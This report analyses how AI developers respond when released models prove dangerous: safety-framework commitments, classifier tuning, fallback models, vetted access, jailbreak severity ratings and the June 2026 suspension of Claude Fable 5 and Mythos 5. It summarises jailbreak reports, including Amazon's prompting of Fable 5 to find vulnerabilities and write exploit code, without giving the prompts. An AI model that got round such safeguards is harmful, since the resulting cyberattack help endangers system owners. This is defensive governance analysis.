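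The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Among its own plans for released models, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers, bug bounties, and a system that exempts trusted users from some of the blocking. The policy no longer sets out what the company will do with a model on sale if those protections fail.

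Anthropic's policy replaces the old sequence with a decision. Staff write a Risk Report, which must explain whether the benefits of Anthropic's models justify their risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make the "ultimate determination" about the report and any deployment plans that follow from it. If the company's safeguards later differ from those a report describes, Anthropic promises to bring them back into line or to track and report the noteworthy changes. It also promises to delay development and deployment in certain situations that depend on what its competitors are doing. The policy does not state whether a delay could include withdrawing a model already released.

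In April 2026 Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy that it remained free to pause development in any circumstances, even if the policy did not require it. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, goes a little further by stating that the company "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer, even in situations its specific commitments do not cover. The policy's four main sections contain no rule on withdrawing a model or deleting its weights.

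The deadlines in Version 3.4 apply to documents. The information in each regular Risk Report can be at most 30 days old. The company must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than any it has analysed publicly. It must also publish one when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has analysed. Neither rule clearly covers a public model that turns out to be more dangerous than expected months after its release, so an analysis of it could wait for the next regular report.

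The change would matter if Anthropic had to act on its own thresholds. Under version 3.4, the threshold crossing that Anthropic announced in November 2026 can lead to an outside review of its reports and, depending on its competitors, to delays. It does not by itself require Anthropic to restrict any released model. Version 2.2 would not have settled whether Anthropic had to do so either, since its higher research threshold called for at least ASL-4 security, which Anthropic had not defined.

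The missing clause supports only limited conclusions, for two reasons. First, Anthropic publishes other documents, including a Frontier Compliance Framework from December 2025, and says it handles some legal requirements separately from the policy. It may also have kept its internal emergency procedures. Second, a company can withdraw a model without a clause requiring it to do so. Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 on the US government's order four months after section 6.2 was removed.

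### Weaker wording elsewhere

Anthropic gave its reasons, but Stelling and colleagues found that two other companies weakened their wording on released models without a clear justification when they rewrote their frameworks during the study.

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's safety framework listed what monitoring after release should draw on, including incidents of misuse and continued testing of safeguards. Version 3.0 refers only to "post-market monitoring". The company committed in version 2.0 to updating its safety case (its structured argument that a model is acceptably safe) through further testing and changes to its threat models, but version 3.0 says it "may" do so if monitoring makes this seem necessary. The company also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", so outsiders no longer know who would make the decision.

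xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and a final one in August. In the draft it committed to notify law enforcement "immediately" in an emergency, and in the final version it "may notify" them. The draft had capability thresholds and the final version did not. In July, between the two, xAI released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft. A draft binds nobody, and changes in public wording do not prove that a company's internal practice changed. But this is the situation that if-then commitments exist for, a model on the market that is over the line, and here the line disappeared.

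### The argument over discretion

Companies have a real argument for keeping their commitments flexible, and Anthropic has made it most fully. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. Its 2023 policy did specify tests in advance, but a year later the company concluded that such tests could miss new risks or be too cautious about old ones. Its most accurate tests also changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Simkin and colleagues make a similar point about safeguards at NVIDIA, where they consider it infeasible to assign a specific control to every risk across all the company's models.

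A fixed response can also be the wrong one. A company that had committed to withdrawing any model with a broken safeguard would have to cut off hospitals and emergency services along with everyone else, even if blocking requests on one subject would have been enough. Anthropic's concern that strict rules discourage companies from admitting that a model has crossed a threshold is another argument against fixed responses.

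Vague commitments are a problem for everybody outside the company. Stelling and colleagues conclude that they make it hard to predict what a company will do, to judge whether its planned response is adequate, or to determine whether it kept its word. xAI promised that it "may" shut a system down, so leaving one running despite a material and unjustifiable risk would not break that promise. If Anthropic had done the same under version 2.2, without adequate interim measures, its staff, its board and the press could have identified the sentence it violated. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, which may make violations more serious. But what counts as a violation remains unclear, and a company can reduce its risk of a fine by promising less.

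OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol shows how hard this is to judge from outside. In the version of its framework that the study scored, OpenAI promised to halt further development at critical thresholds. It has since put both models on sale, with added safeguards, despite rating them critical for cybersecurity. This may not be a breach, since a promise to halt may allow a company to continue once its safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI may have changed its framework. To check, an outsider would compare the added safeguards with those OpenAI had promised for models rated critical, but Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI described its security measures in detail for models rated high and not for those rated critical.

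Uncertainty seems a good reason for a framework to leave the choice of measure open, because nobody can know in advance whether the right answer to an unforeseen danger will be a filter, a usage limit or a full withdrawal. It seems a weak reason to leave open who makes the decision, how long they have and what the company must publish afterwards, since these do not depend on knowing the danger. A company could commit that, within a week of a credible report that a released model exceeds a threshold, a named officer will decide whether to restrict it, withdraw it or leave it alone, and will give the board the reasons in writing. That would preserve nearly all of the company's discretion while giving outsiders a commitment they can check.

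Most parts of a plan for restricting or withdrawing a released model already appear in at least one company's framework. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had a trigger and an order of steps, and Microsoft retests its models at least every six months. OpenAI's board can reverse a decision by the company's leaders, and NVIDIA promises drills. Stelling and colleagues caution that a practice that works for one company may not work for another. They also note that companies behind the frontier may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to act on them. That description fits NVIDIA's last resort.

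Outside checks could make up for some of the vagueness, and the researchers gave credit for them on certain criteria. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a review of whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. The reviewers don't assess outcomes, so they could establish whether an officer had decided within a week, but not whether the decision was wise. Version 3.4 sets no time limit for deciding what to do about a released model, so the reviewers have no such deadline to check.

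## Narrowing access and patching safeguards

When a company learns of a weakness in a released model, it usually keeps the model available and changes the controls around it. The change can take minutes or weeks, depending on the control. These controls work for hosted models.

### Tightening and retraining classifiers

A classifier gives each request or answer a score for how dangerous it looks and blocks everything above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off only requires changing a setting, so a prepared company can do it in minutes. The classifier then blocks more of the dangerous requests, but also more of the harmless ones. It may still miss an attack unlike anything in its training data, because such an attack can get a very low score.

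Retraining the classifier takes longer. The developer collects examples of what got through and adds harmless requests on the same subject, so that the classifier does not learn to block the whole subject. The developer then trains a new version and tests it on old attacks as well as the new one. The repair fails if the examples are too narrow, or if the new version gets worse at something the old one did well.

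The fullest public account of such a repair is Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour Amazon reported while the model was offline under a US government order. It reports that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, the user sees a notice and an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

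The 99% figure measures how well the patch worked against one reported technique and does not predict how the classifier would do against an unreported one. Anthropic also wrote that government researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extremely strong, but this is the company's summary of the researchers' view.

The patch made Fable 5 worse for honest users, because the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how large the increase is, so outsiders cannot weigh it against the 99% figure.

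Anthropic had the patch ready by 30 June, 18 days after the order. The company spent part of that time reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon, so the training took at most 18 days. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken the model, apparently obtaining information useful for cyberattacks, and that the government acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. Anthropic regards the technique's output as routine defensive work. The two accounts differ on how serious the jailbreak was, but both imply that Anthropic had no patch ready when the order came.

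### The safety margin

Classifiers make mistakes, so Anthropic sets the cut-off on the harmless side of the line between harmless and harmful requests, and a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The "safety margin" is its name for the probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks anyway. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, knowing that this would frustrate users, because it wanted to offer the model's other abilities widely.

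The margin also limits the harm from some jailbreaks. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it gets past the classifier only for requests inside the margin, which are very unlikely to be harmful. A narrow harmful jailbreak elicits a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one elicits a whole class of them. Anthropic classed every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June as minor.

After the model's return, Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should do with different kinds of request:

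- They should block all prohibited uses, such as building ransomware or sabotaging a power grid.
- They should also block high-risk work that professionals do legitimately, such as penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses). The same request can be legitimate or criminal depending on who sends it and with what authorisation, and Anthropic wants better ways of limiting access to known good users before it allows such work.
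- They should let through many lower-risk requests, such as finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find, but they still block a large fraction of these as part of the margin.
- They should allow ordinary defensive work such as debugging and installing patches, so any block there is probably a mistake.

A company can narrow the margin again when its classifiers improve. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September, Anthropic announced that people could use the new model to find software vulnerabilities, but not to develop exploits for them. With this change and more precise classifiers, users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. In June, Amazon's technique had mostly produced a list of vulnerabilities. The June patch therefore seems to have blocked a kind of work that Anthropic opened to everyone two months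 later, and to have inconvenienced programmers in doing so.

### What blocking costs honest users

Harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate classifier blocks far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose a model receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. If the classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the harmless ones, it blocks 99 harmful requests and about 50,000 harmless ones a day, so only about one blocked request in 500 is harmful.

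The table varies the cut-off. All the rates are assumptions, chosen to show how the trade-off behaves.

| Cut-off | Harmful caught | Harmless wrongly blocked | Harmful blocked per day | Harmful missed per day | Harmless blocked per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 90% | 0.05% | 90 | 10 | 5,000 |
| Middle | 99% | 0.5% | 99 | 1 | 50,000 |
| Strict | 99.9% | 5% | 99.9 | 0.1 | 500,000 |

Moving from the loose to the middle setting stops nine more harmful requests a day and blocks 45,000 more harmless ones, or 5,000 for each harmful request stopped. Moving from the middle to the strict setting stops 0.9 more harmful requests a day and blocks another 450,000 harmless ones, or 500,000 per harmful request stopped. Blocking that many harmless requests to stop one harmful one would be absurd for spam, but it might be reasonable if one missed request could help someone build a biological weapon.

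The daily count of misses can make the classifier look better than it is. It is calculated as if each harmful request had the same chance of getting through, but a determined attacker tries many versions of a request and then reuses the one that works. In the middle row, the one miss a day could be a different amateur each time or, much worse, the same skilled person getting an answer every day.

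A better classifier avoids part of this trade-off, and Anthropic's have improved a good deal. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test of an early version on a random sample of 5,000 conversations from the Claude app. The classifier raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and added 23.7% to the computing needed to answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor with two stages. The first is a check that uses very little computing and runs on every exchange, and the second is a separate classifier built from a small Claude model. The system refused 0.05% of real traffic, and its computing overhead was 3.5% of the previous generation's. People trying to break it found no universal jailbreak that got it to answer all eight test questions in even half the detail an unprotected model gives. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, the model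 in the example would wrongly refuse about 5,000 requests a day, as in the table's loose row, but would not necessarily have that row's ten misses.

Fable 5's safeguards were much broader. At launch, Anthropic expected them to trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05%, because a session can contain many requests, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the size of the margin caused most of the disruption to users.

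A company can later narrow a safeguard that blocks too many harmless requests, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 7 August 2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because its tests showed that Fable 5 could significantly help someone trying to do harm. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the classifier's constitution, the written rules that separate permitted from blocked content, and described the harmless uses in detail. They consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. In Anthropic's tests, biology requests went to a weaker model about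 85% less often after the change.

A cut of that size would reduce the 50,000 harmless requests blocked in the example to 7,500. Anthropic gave no matching figure for harmful requests caught before and after the change, so it may have weakened protection somewhat. The change mainly helped people asking about lab results, symptoms or schoolwork. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, which left Fable 5 unusable for professional drug development.

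### Fallback models

Sending blocked requests to a fallback model makes false alarms less harmful, because a legitimate user gets a weaker answer instead of none. The switch happens as soon as a classifier flags a request, but only if the developer has built the connection beforehand. A fallback also lets a company sell a stronger model with a very cautious classifier.

Comparing Fable 5.1 with Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards for vetted customers, gives some idea of how much the safeguards still reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. On a test of operating a computer, Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 zero for any task in which a safeguard intervened. One interruption can spoil hours of work, so safeguards may affect long tasks more than the share of blocked requests suggests.

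A fallback to a weaker model fails if that model can also do the dangerous task. Each new generation makes this more likely, because the previous generation's best model becomes the fallback. In its September tests, Anthropic sent blocked biology tasks to Claude Opus 5 but blocked cybersecurity tasks to the older Opus 4.8, so the right fallback can differ by subject.

With a notice, honest users know that something has changed and can rephrase the request or complain. Anthropic didn't always provide one. Willison (2026), a software and AI blogger, quotes the company's plan to limit Fable 5 silently when people used it to develop competing models. The company would neither notify these users nor switch to a fallback. It expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, which would be 3,000 requests a day in the example above. Hidden limits make it harder for an attacker to find out what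 works, but a user flagged by mistake gets worse answers and has no reason to suspect it.

### Features, usage limits and accounts

A company can quickly switch off a feature that its servers control, which helps when the danger comes from that one feature. In September, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation in one particular way, because people had been using this option to copy the model's abilities. Removing such a feature from everyone at once breaks the software of legitimate customers who depend on it, so existing accounts kept the option until later models. This also left it available to copiers who already had accounts.

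OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also warned that monitoring its models' actions might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work that does not appear directly related to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT and Codex, a user may be able to review the action and continue, but for API customers the task stops.

Usage limits take minutes to change, and they slow attacks that need many attempts. Suppose an attack works once in 1,000 tries and each account may make 50 requests a day. An attacker with one account would need about 20 days, while an attacker with 100 accounts would need less than five hours. How well the limit works therefore depends on how hard it is to open accounts. Among honest users, limits most affect those running automated agents, which make many requests.

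Banning an account also takes only minutes once someone has decided to do it. A correct ban does not affect other users, but a mistaken one takes the whole service away from the customer and from everyone who uses a product the customer built on the model. People can evade bans by opening new accounts. Anthropic reports that those who copy its models on an industrial scale often use thousands of fake accounts.

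OpenAI has added a step between full service and a ban. For accounts that it assesses as higher risk, its GPT-6 Astra model refuses a wider range of cyber requests, and its monitoring systems consider more of the account's activity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the company trained the model to make this range adjustable. The measure does less damage than a ban if the company misjudges someone, so the company can act on weaker evidence. But the measure relies on the account's history, which an attacker with a new account may not have.

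A developer can restrict a model for a particular group only if it can identify the group's members. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so in June it responded to an order to exclude foreign nationals by suspending Fable 5 for everyone.

### Reserving dangerous functions for vetted users

Some dangerous functions are too useful to block completely. Someone defending a hospital's network may need to know whether an attacker could exploit a flaw in it, and a model that can answer that question can also help the attacker. Several companies therefore offer the same model in two forms and limit the riskier functions to users they have vetted.

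OpenAI began a trusted-access program for cybersecurity in February 2026, announced in its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). In May it opened a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure. According to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026), users approved for the highest tier would get a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails.

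The company went further with Astra, the first model it rated as reaching the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the public version can review code for security problems and repair them, but refuses more advanced requests, such as writing code that proves a vulnerability can be exploited. OpenAI planned to give the full cyber functions to a small group of testers first, then widen access through Daybreak, its programme for defenders.

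Anthropic initially limited its Mythos models to selected organisations. It later added groups in industries such as power and healthcare, bringing the total to about 200 in June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). By November it offered Mythos 5.2 through separate verification programmes for security teams and life scientists, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. By default, users of Mythos models must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days so it can look for misuse.

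A developer can close a function to the general public as quickly as it can change a classifier, but letting the right people back in takes much longer. In a 2025 report on its safeguards, Anthropic described checking by hand whether an organisation was legitimate, followed Anthropic's policies and protected its own information well. Fable 5 went on sale in June without professional biology functions, and in September Anthropic had only just enrolled the first participants in its programme for life scientists. In the meantime, researchers had to use weaker models. Small organisations probably fare worst, since they have fewer credentials to show and less time to apply.

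Vetting can fail if the company approves the wrong person or if someone else gets hold of an approved user's access. Anthropic pays outside firms to search forums and black markets for leaked credentials. Access can spread without a sophisticated theft, as it did when contractors obtained a key to Mythos Preview. The company also earns money from the users it approves. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI sees sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. This does not mean that its checks are lax, but outsiders have little way to tell whether they are.

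### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

A company that receives many reports of jailbreaks has to decide which to fix first, and AI developers have no common standard for this. In June Anthropic proposed one, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It rates each jailbreak on four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes the user beyond tools that are already available, including weaker AI models.
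- Breadth is the number of different offensive tasks on which the same technique works.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

A later draft adds the four scores to give a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Staff may raise the result, for example if no repair is likely soon, but they may not lower it.

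Capability gain has the most weight, because a score of zero ends the assessment at CJS-0 regardless of the other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw at that time would have been serious, but today it would rate CJS-0 because every security scanner can find the flaw.

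Measuring capability gain against existing tools makes sense if the aim is to spend effort where attackers gain most, but it makes the rating depend on a comparison that the developer will usually be the first to make. Anthropic's account of Amazon's findings is that weaker models could have done the same. By that account, the capability gain was close to zero and the rating would be at or near the bottom of the scale. The government took a much more serious view. With a shared scale, it would at least have been clear which of the four scores they disagreed about.

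The scale does not yet specify how fast a company must act. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary measures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It has set up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock, and it considers reports from outside researchers through a public programme. But the June proposal sets no deadline for confirming the severity.

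### How quickly safeguards can learn

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed evidence on how quickly safeguards can be repaired. It describes an automated system for updating a classifier sold by Sangfor, a Chinese technology company. The classifier is small, with 1.7 billion weights, and screens the requests and answers of larger models. Previously, Sangfor's staff labelled new examples by hand and retrained the classifier, which took 40 to 90 hours of work for each new threat.

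The automated process takes 16 to 24 hours. Staff spend about two hours confirming that a threat is real and collecting at least 30 examples. Other AI models then write about 4,000 harmful and harmless training examples in about five hours. Another three hours or so of checking removes mistakes and concentrates the set on cases the current classifier gets wrong. Training takes about six hours, and some rounds need eight more for corrections.

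The new version goes into service only if it scores at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and loses no more than five points on any earlier one. The score, called F1, falls when the classifier misses harmful requests or blocks harmless ones. Between April and June 2026 the system handled 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on an attack in a language the models had little training data for, and staff took over.

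Ming and colleagues published detailed results for six of these threats. On requests about helping people gamble, the original classifier caught 43% of harmful requests and wrongly blocked 18% of harmless ones. After the update, it caught 99% and wrongly blocked 1.5%. The 1.5% figure comes from test sets built around the threat, so it does not predict how much ordinary traffic the classifier would block. Over six updates, scores rose on five of six standard tests of general performance and fell by a quarter of a point on the other.

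These results come from people with a stake in the product, and the conditions were favourable. The system handles only single exchanges, whereas many dangerous uses of a model unfold over a long conversation. The response time is measured from when staff confirm a threat, so it excludes the time the threat went unnoticed. Still, the study suggests that training need not be the slow part of a repair, even for a much larger classifier. Anthropic probably used most of the weeks it needed for its two Fable 5 updates to decide what to block and to test the changes.

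Ming and colleagues deliberately kept the human check at the start. If the system learned from live traffic without supervision, attackers could corrupt it by feeding it misleading examples.

Academic experiments also find that classifiers can learn to detect a new kind of attack from a few examples or training updates. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) gave two detectors between 0 and 50 examples of an unfamiliar kind of attack and tested each on the same 100 samples, repeating every setting five times. Both detectors failed with no examples, but with five to ten they improved dramatically and remained reliable on the older data. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a classifier that detects unusual prompts and trains on them. On some attacks, it reached its best performance in two update steps, while a larger rival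 needed four to six. AdaptiveGuard's score on familiar prompts stayed at 85% to 86%.

However, fast learning helps only if the system detects the new threat. When Ming and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard on their six threats, it never adapted to two of them, both new kinds of misinformation, because their ordinary wording did not look unusual enough to set off its detector.

### Do patches only close known gaps?

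One objection to patching is that it closes only the reported gap, and the Sangfor results largely support this. After the classifier's first update, its score on the threat it had just learned rose from 73 to 97. Its score on a kind of political misinformation it had not yet learned rose only from 22 to 25, then reached 99 after an update aimed at that threat. The updates did help against other versions of the same threat. The final classifier scored between 92 and 97 on reproductions of published attacks that it had never trained on but that belonged to families it had learned. A patch can therefore cover more than the exact case reported, but a company should not expect it to help against a different kind of attack.

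Anthropic accepts that making a model immune to jailbreaks is probably impossible, but argues that several layers of protection, combined with quick repair, can make misuse so slow and expensive that few people succeed. OpenAI likewise combines refusals by the model, classifiers, and later analysis of suspicious activity. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If a classifier then stopped 99% of the remaining 8.5%, fewer than one in 1,000 requests would get through both layers. That calculation assumes that the layers fail independently, which is optimistic because attackers look for prompts that defeat all of them at once.

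The value of quick repair depends on how often new gaps appear. Suppose that attackers find a serious new jailbreak every 30 days. If the company detects and patches each one within two days, the model is exposed about 7% of the time. If each takes 18 days, it is exposed 60% of the time. Patching can keep exposure low even if new jailbreaks keep appearing, provided that the company fixes each one much faster than attackers find the next.

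*Rapid Response* (2024), an early study of this approach, finds it likely to work when the developer can discover new jailbreaks before attackers exploit them, update its system quickly, and act before the harm adds up, which requires each failure to be fairly low-stakes. Fraud and many routine cyberattacks meet this last condition because they need repeated use, and a fix after the first few cases prevents most of the damage. Help with a biological weapon does not meet it. If one complete answer is enough, the developer has to prevent the first success, because a patch the next day comes too late. For this kind of danger, a wide safety margin and vetted access seem to justify the burden on honest users, though they may not for routine hacking.

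Even a company that repairs its safeguards quickly needs a fallback for when no repair works. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a hypothetical company that keeps attacking its own safeguards after release and gives itself one month to respond when the estimated risk rises. In a simulation of the worst case, a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats the safeguards and the company cannot find a defence. The risk stays low because the company restricts access to the model before much harm builds up. This result depends on the example's assumptions about how quickly people could misuse the model, and on the company's willingness to cut off its customers when the month ends.

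## Switching off a hosted model

If a patch is not ready in time, a developer can end all outside access to a hosted model. Ending access is simple, but keeping customers' products working without the model and deciding when to bring it back are harder.

### What happens to requests

A request to a hosted model includes the model's name. The servers check whether the account may use that model, then pass the request to the machines that run it. To end access, the developer changes this check to reject every request for the model and leaves the weights where they are.

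The servers can answer requests for the withdrawn model with an error or send them to a fallback model. An error makes the change obvious, but it stops any product whose software has no other model to call. Rerouting keeps the product running, but a customer who gets no notice may look for the cause of changed outputs in its own software.

Customers' software often retries a request a few seconds after an error. This works when a server is briefly overloaded, but every request to a withdrawn model will fail. The error message therefore has to make clear that the model has been withdrawn, and the customer's software has to recognise this and switch to another model.

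A shutdown disrupts long tasks the most, because an agent working for hours sends many requests in sequence and the next one fails in the middle of the job. If the customer's software has saved a record of the work, a fallback model can continue, although it has to carry out a stronger model's plan. Otherwise the work is lost, and the agent may leave half-finished changes in a program or a database. The developer could let running tasks finish and refuse only new ones, but an attacker with a running task would then keep access too.

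The fallback model also has to handle the extra traffic. Suppose the withdrawn model handled 30% of a company's requests and the fallback handled 20%. If all the traffic moves, the fallback must handle 50%, or 2.5 times its usual load. The machines that ran the withdrawn model are now free, but the company has to load the fallback's weights onto them before they can help. Until then, some customers who never used the withdrawn model will also get errors.

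### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The best-documented shutdown took place on 12 June 2026. Three days earlier, Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public. It had also released Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

The order followed a complaint from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026), a trade-press article that relies partly on *Wall Street Journal* reporting, describes how Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took his researchers' jailbreak to officials in Washington on Thursday 11 June. Anthropic received the order the next day, and a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

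Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an instruction to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that evening, apologised to them, and called the order a misunderstanding.

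Public records cover the evening in detail. Pulsetic's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) reproduces the notice on Anthropic's status page, and IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces the one from Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud company that also sold the models. The blogger Willison (2026) ran a program that sent Fable 5 a one-word greeting about once a minute until the model stopped answering.

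| Time on 12 June (US Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the order |
| 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension |
| 9:01 p.m. | Willison can still use Fable 5 in the Claude app and Claude Code |
| 9:26 p.m. | AWS tells customers that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions |
| 9:59 p.m. | Willison's program gets an error, a minute after its last successful request |
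| 10:03 p.m. | Anthropic's status log records raised error rates on Claude Opus 4.8, the suggested replacement |

Willison lost access 4 hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived. Other customers may have lost it earlier or later, and the records don't show how Anthropic divided those hours between legal questions and technical work. The change took effect within a minute or so of reaching his account. The error was a 404, which normally means that something does not exist, and its message recommended Opus 4.8 and linked to Anthropic's statement.

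A customer watching the status page had 69 minutes' warning before Willison's cut-off on a Friday night. Both copies of the notices label the incident "minor", even though customers had lost the strongest model on general sale. This may be because Anthropic's other models kept working. A business that set its alerts to ignore minor incidents could have missed the withdrawal until its own software failed.

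The errors on Opus 4.8 began four minutes after Willison's cut-off, as they would if traffic had suddenly moved to the fallback. The timing could be a coincidence, though. The log, which IsDown (2026) also copied, lists no cause, and Opus 4.8 had similar trouble on 8 June, the day before Fable 5 went on sale.

### What customers lost

The State of AI reports that running sessions failed while new requests went to Opus 4.8 without notice. More usefully, Claude Marketplaces, a newsletter for Claude users, separates new sessions, which fell back to another model, from API calls that named Fable 5, which returned errors, as Willison's did. So a person typing into an app probably got a weaker model, and a product built on the API stopped working unless its maker had planned for such errors. Teams that had spent the week building Fable 5 into their agents were among those who got errors.

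Companies that resold the model also lost access to it. GitHub, whose Copilot programming assistant offers models from several developers, suspended Fable 5 in every version of Copilot that day and told users that the other Claude models still worked (GitHub, 2026).

The order concerned American security, but the model was shut down worldwide. CXM (2026), a trade publication on customer service, quotes the British MP Alistair Carns as writing that British researchers had been studying the model, companies had been testing it and hospitals had been "piloting it". The model had been released only three days earlier, and these uses were still trials. The reports describe disruption but don't quantify it. It would presumably have been much worse if the model had been on sale for a year and hospitals had come to depend on it.

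Security teams that used Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems may have had the fewest alternatives. The order was meant to make cyberattacks harder, but it left these teams without this defensive tool for at least two weeks. Some could probably return to the earlier Mythos Preview, because Anthropic left all its other models running.

Customers also needed to check that their fallback model would remain available. Anthropic had already scheduled Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 for retirement on 15 June, three days after the suspension. Software that switched from Fable 5 to either of them would have worked over the weekend and failed again on Monday.

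### How a partial ban became a full shutdown

The US order covered only foreign nationals, according to CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality while people were using the models, so it could be sure of excluding all foreign nationals only by excluding everyone.

Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreign citizens living in the United States. An internet address shows roughly where someone is, but neither it nor a payment card establishes citizenship.

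Checking nationality gets harder with each company between Anthropic and the user. Anthropic could in principle ask its own subscribers for a passport. For a business account, it would need to know the nationality of every employee who used the model, and for a product built on the API, the nationality of people it has no direct dealings with. *Total Recall*, an analysis by the business research firm Forrester, argues that Anthropic could have avoided the full suspension if it had been able to prove that it and its customers could keep non-citizens out. Forrester adds that actually keeping them out is far harder than saying it can be done, especially where partners host or resell the model.

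An imperfect check would probably not have satisfied the order, which allowed no exceptions. If 100 million foreign nationals used a model and a check correctly identified 99% of them, a million people excluded by the order would still have access. That success rate would be good enough for a developer trying to slow down spammers, but it would leave a company in breach of the order.

A developer may also cut off every user without a government order. If it learns that members of a criminal group are misusing its model but cannot tell their accounts from anyone else's, it has to choose between letting the group keep using the model and cutting off everyone.

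This does not mean every developer should collect its users' passports, which would greatly reduce privacy, create a target for thieves, and exclude people without documents. Checking a short allowlist of essential users in advance has much smaller drawbacks, though it would not protect users covered by an order. After the June order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig went further in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advising AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls for checking users' nationality.

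### Bringing the models back

Access returned in stages. On 26 June the US government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. On 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier for Fable 5, the government lifted the controls on that model. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services worldwide the next day, and to AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry a little later. On 30 June some partners who had used Mythos 5 before the order, including foreign ones, were still waiting while Anthropic and the government discussed wider access.

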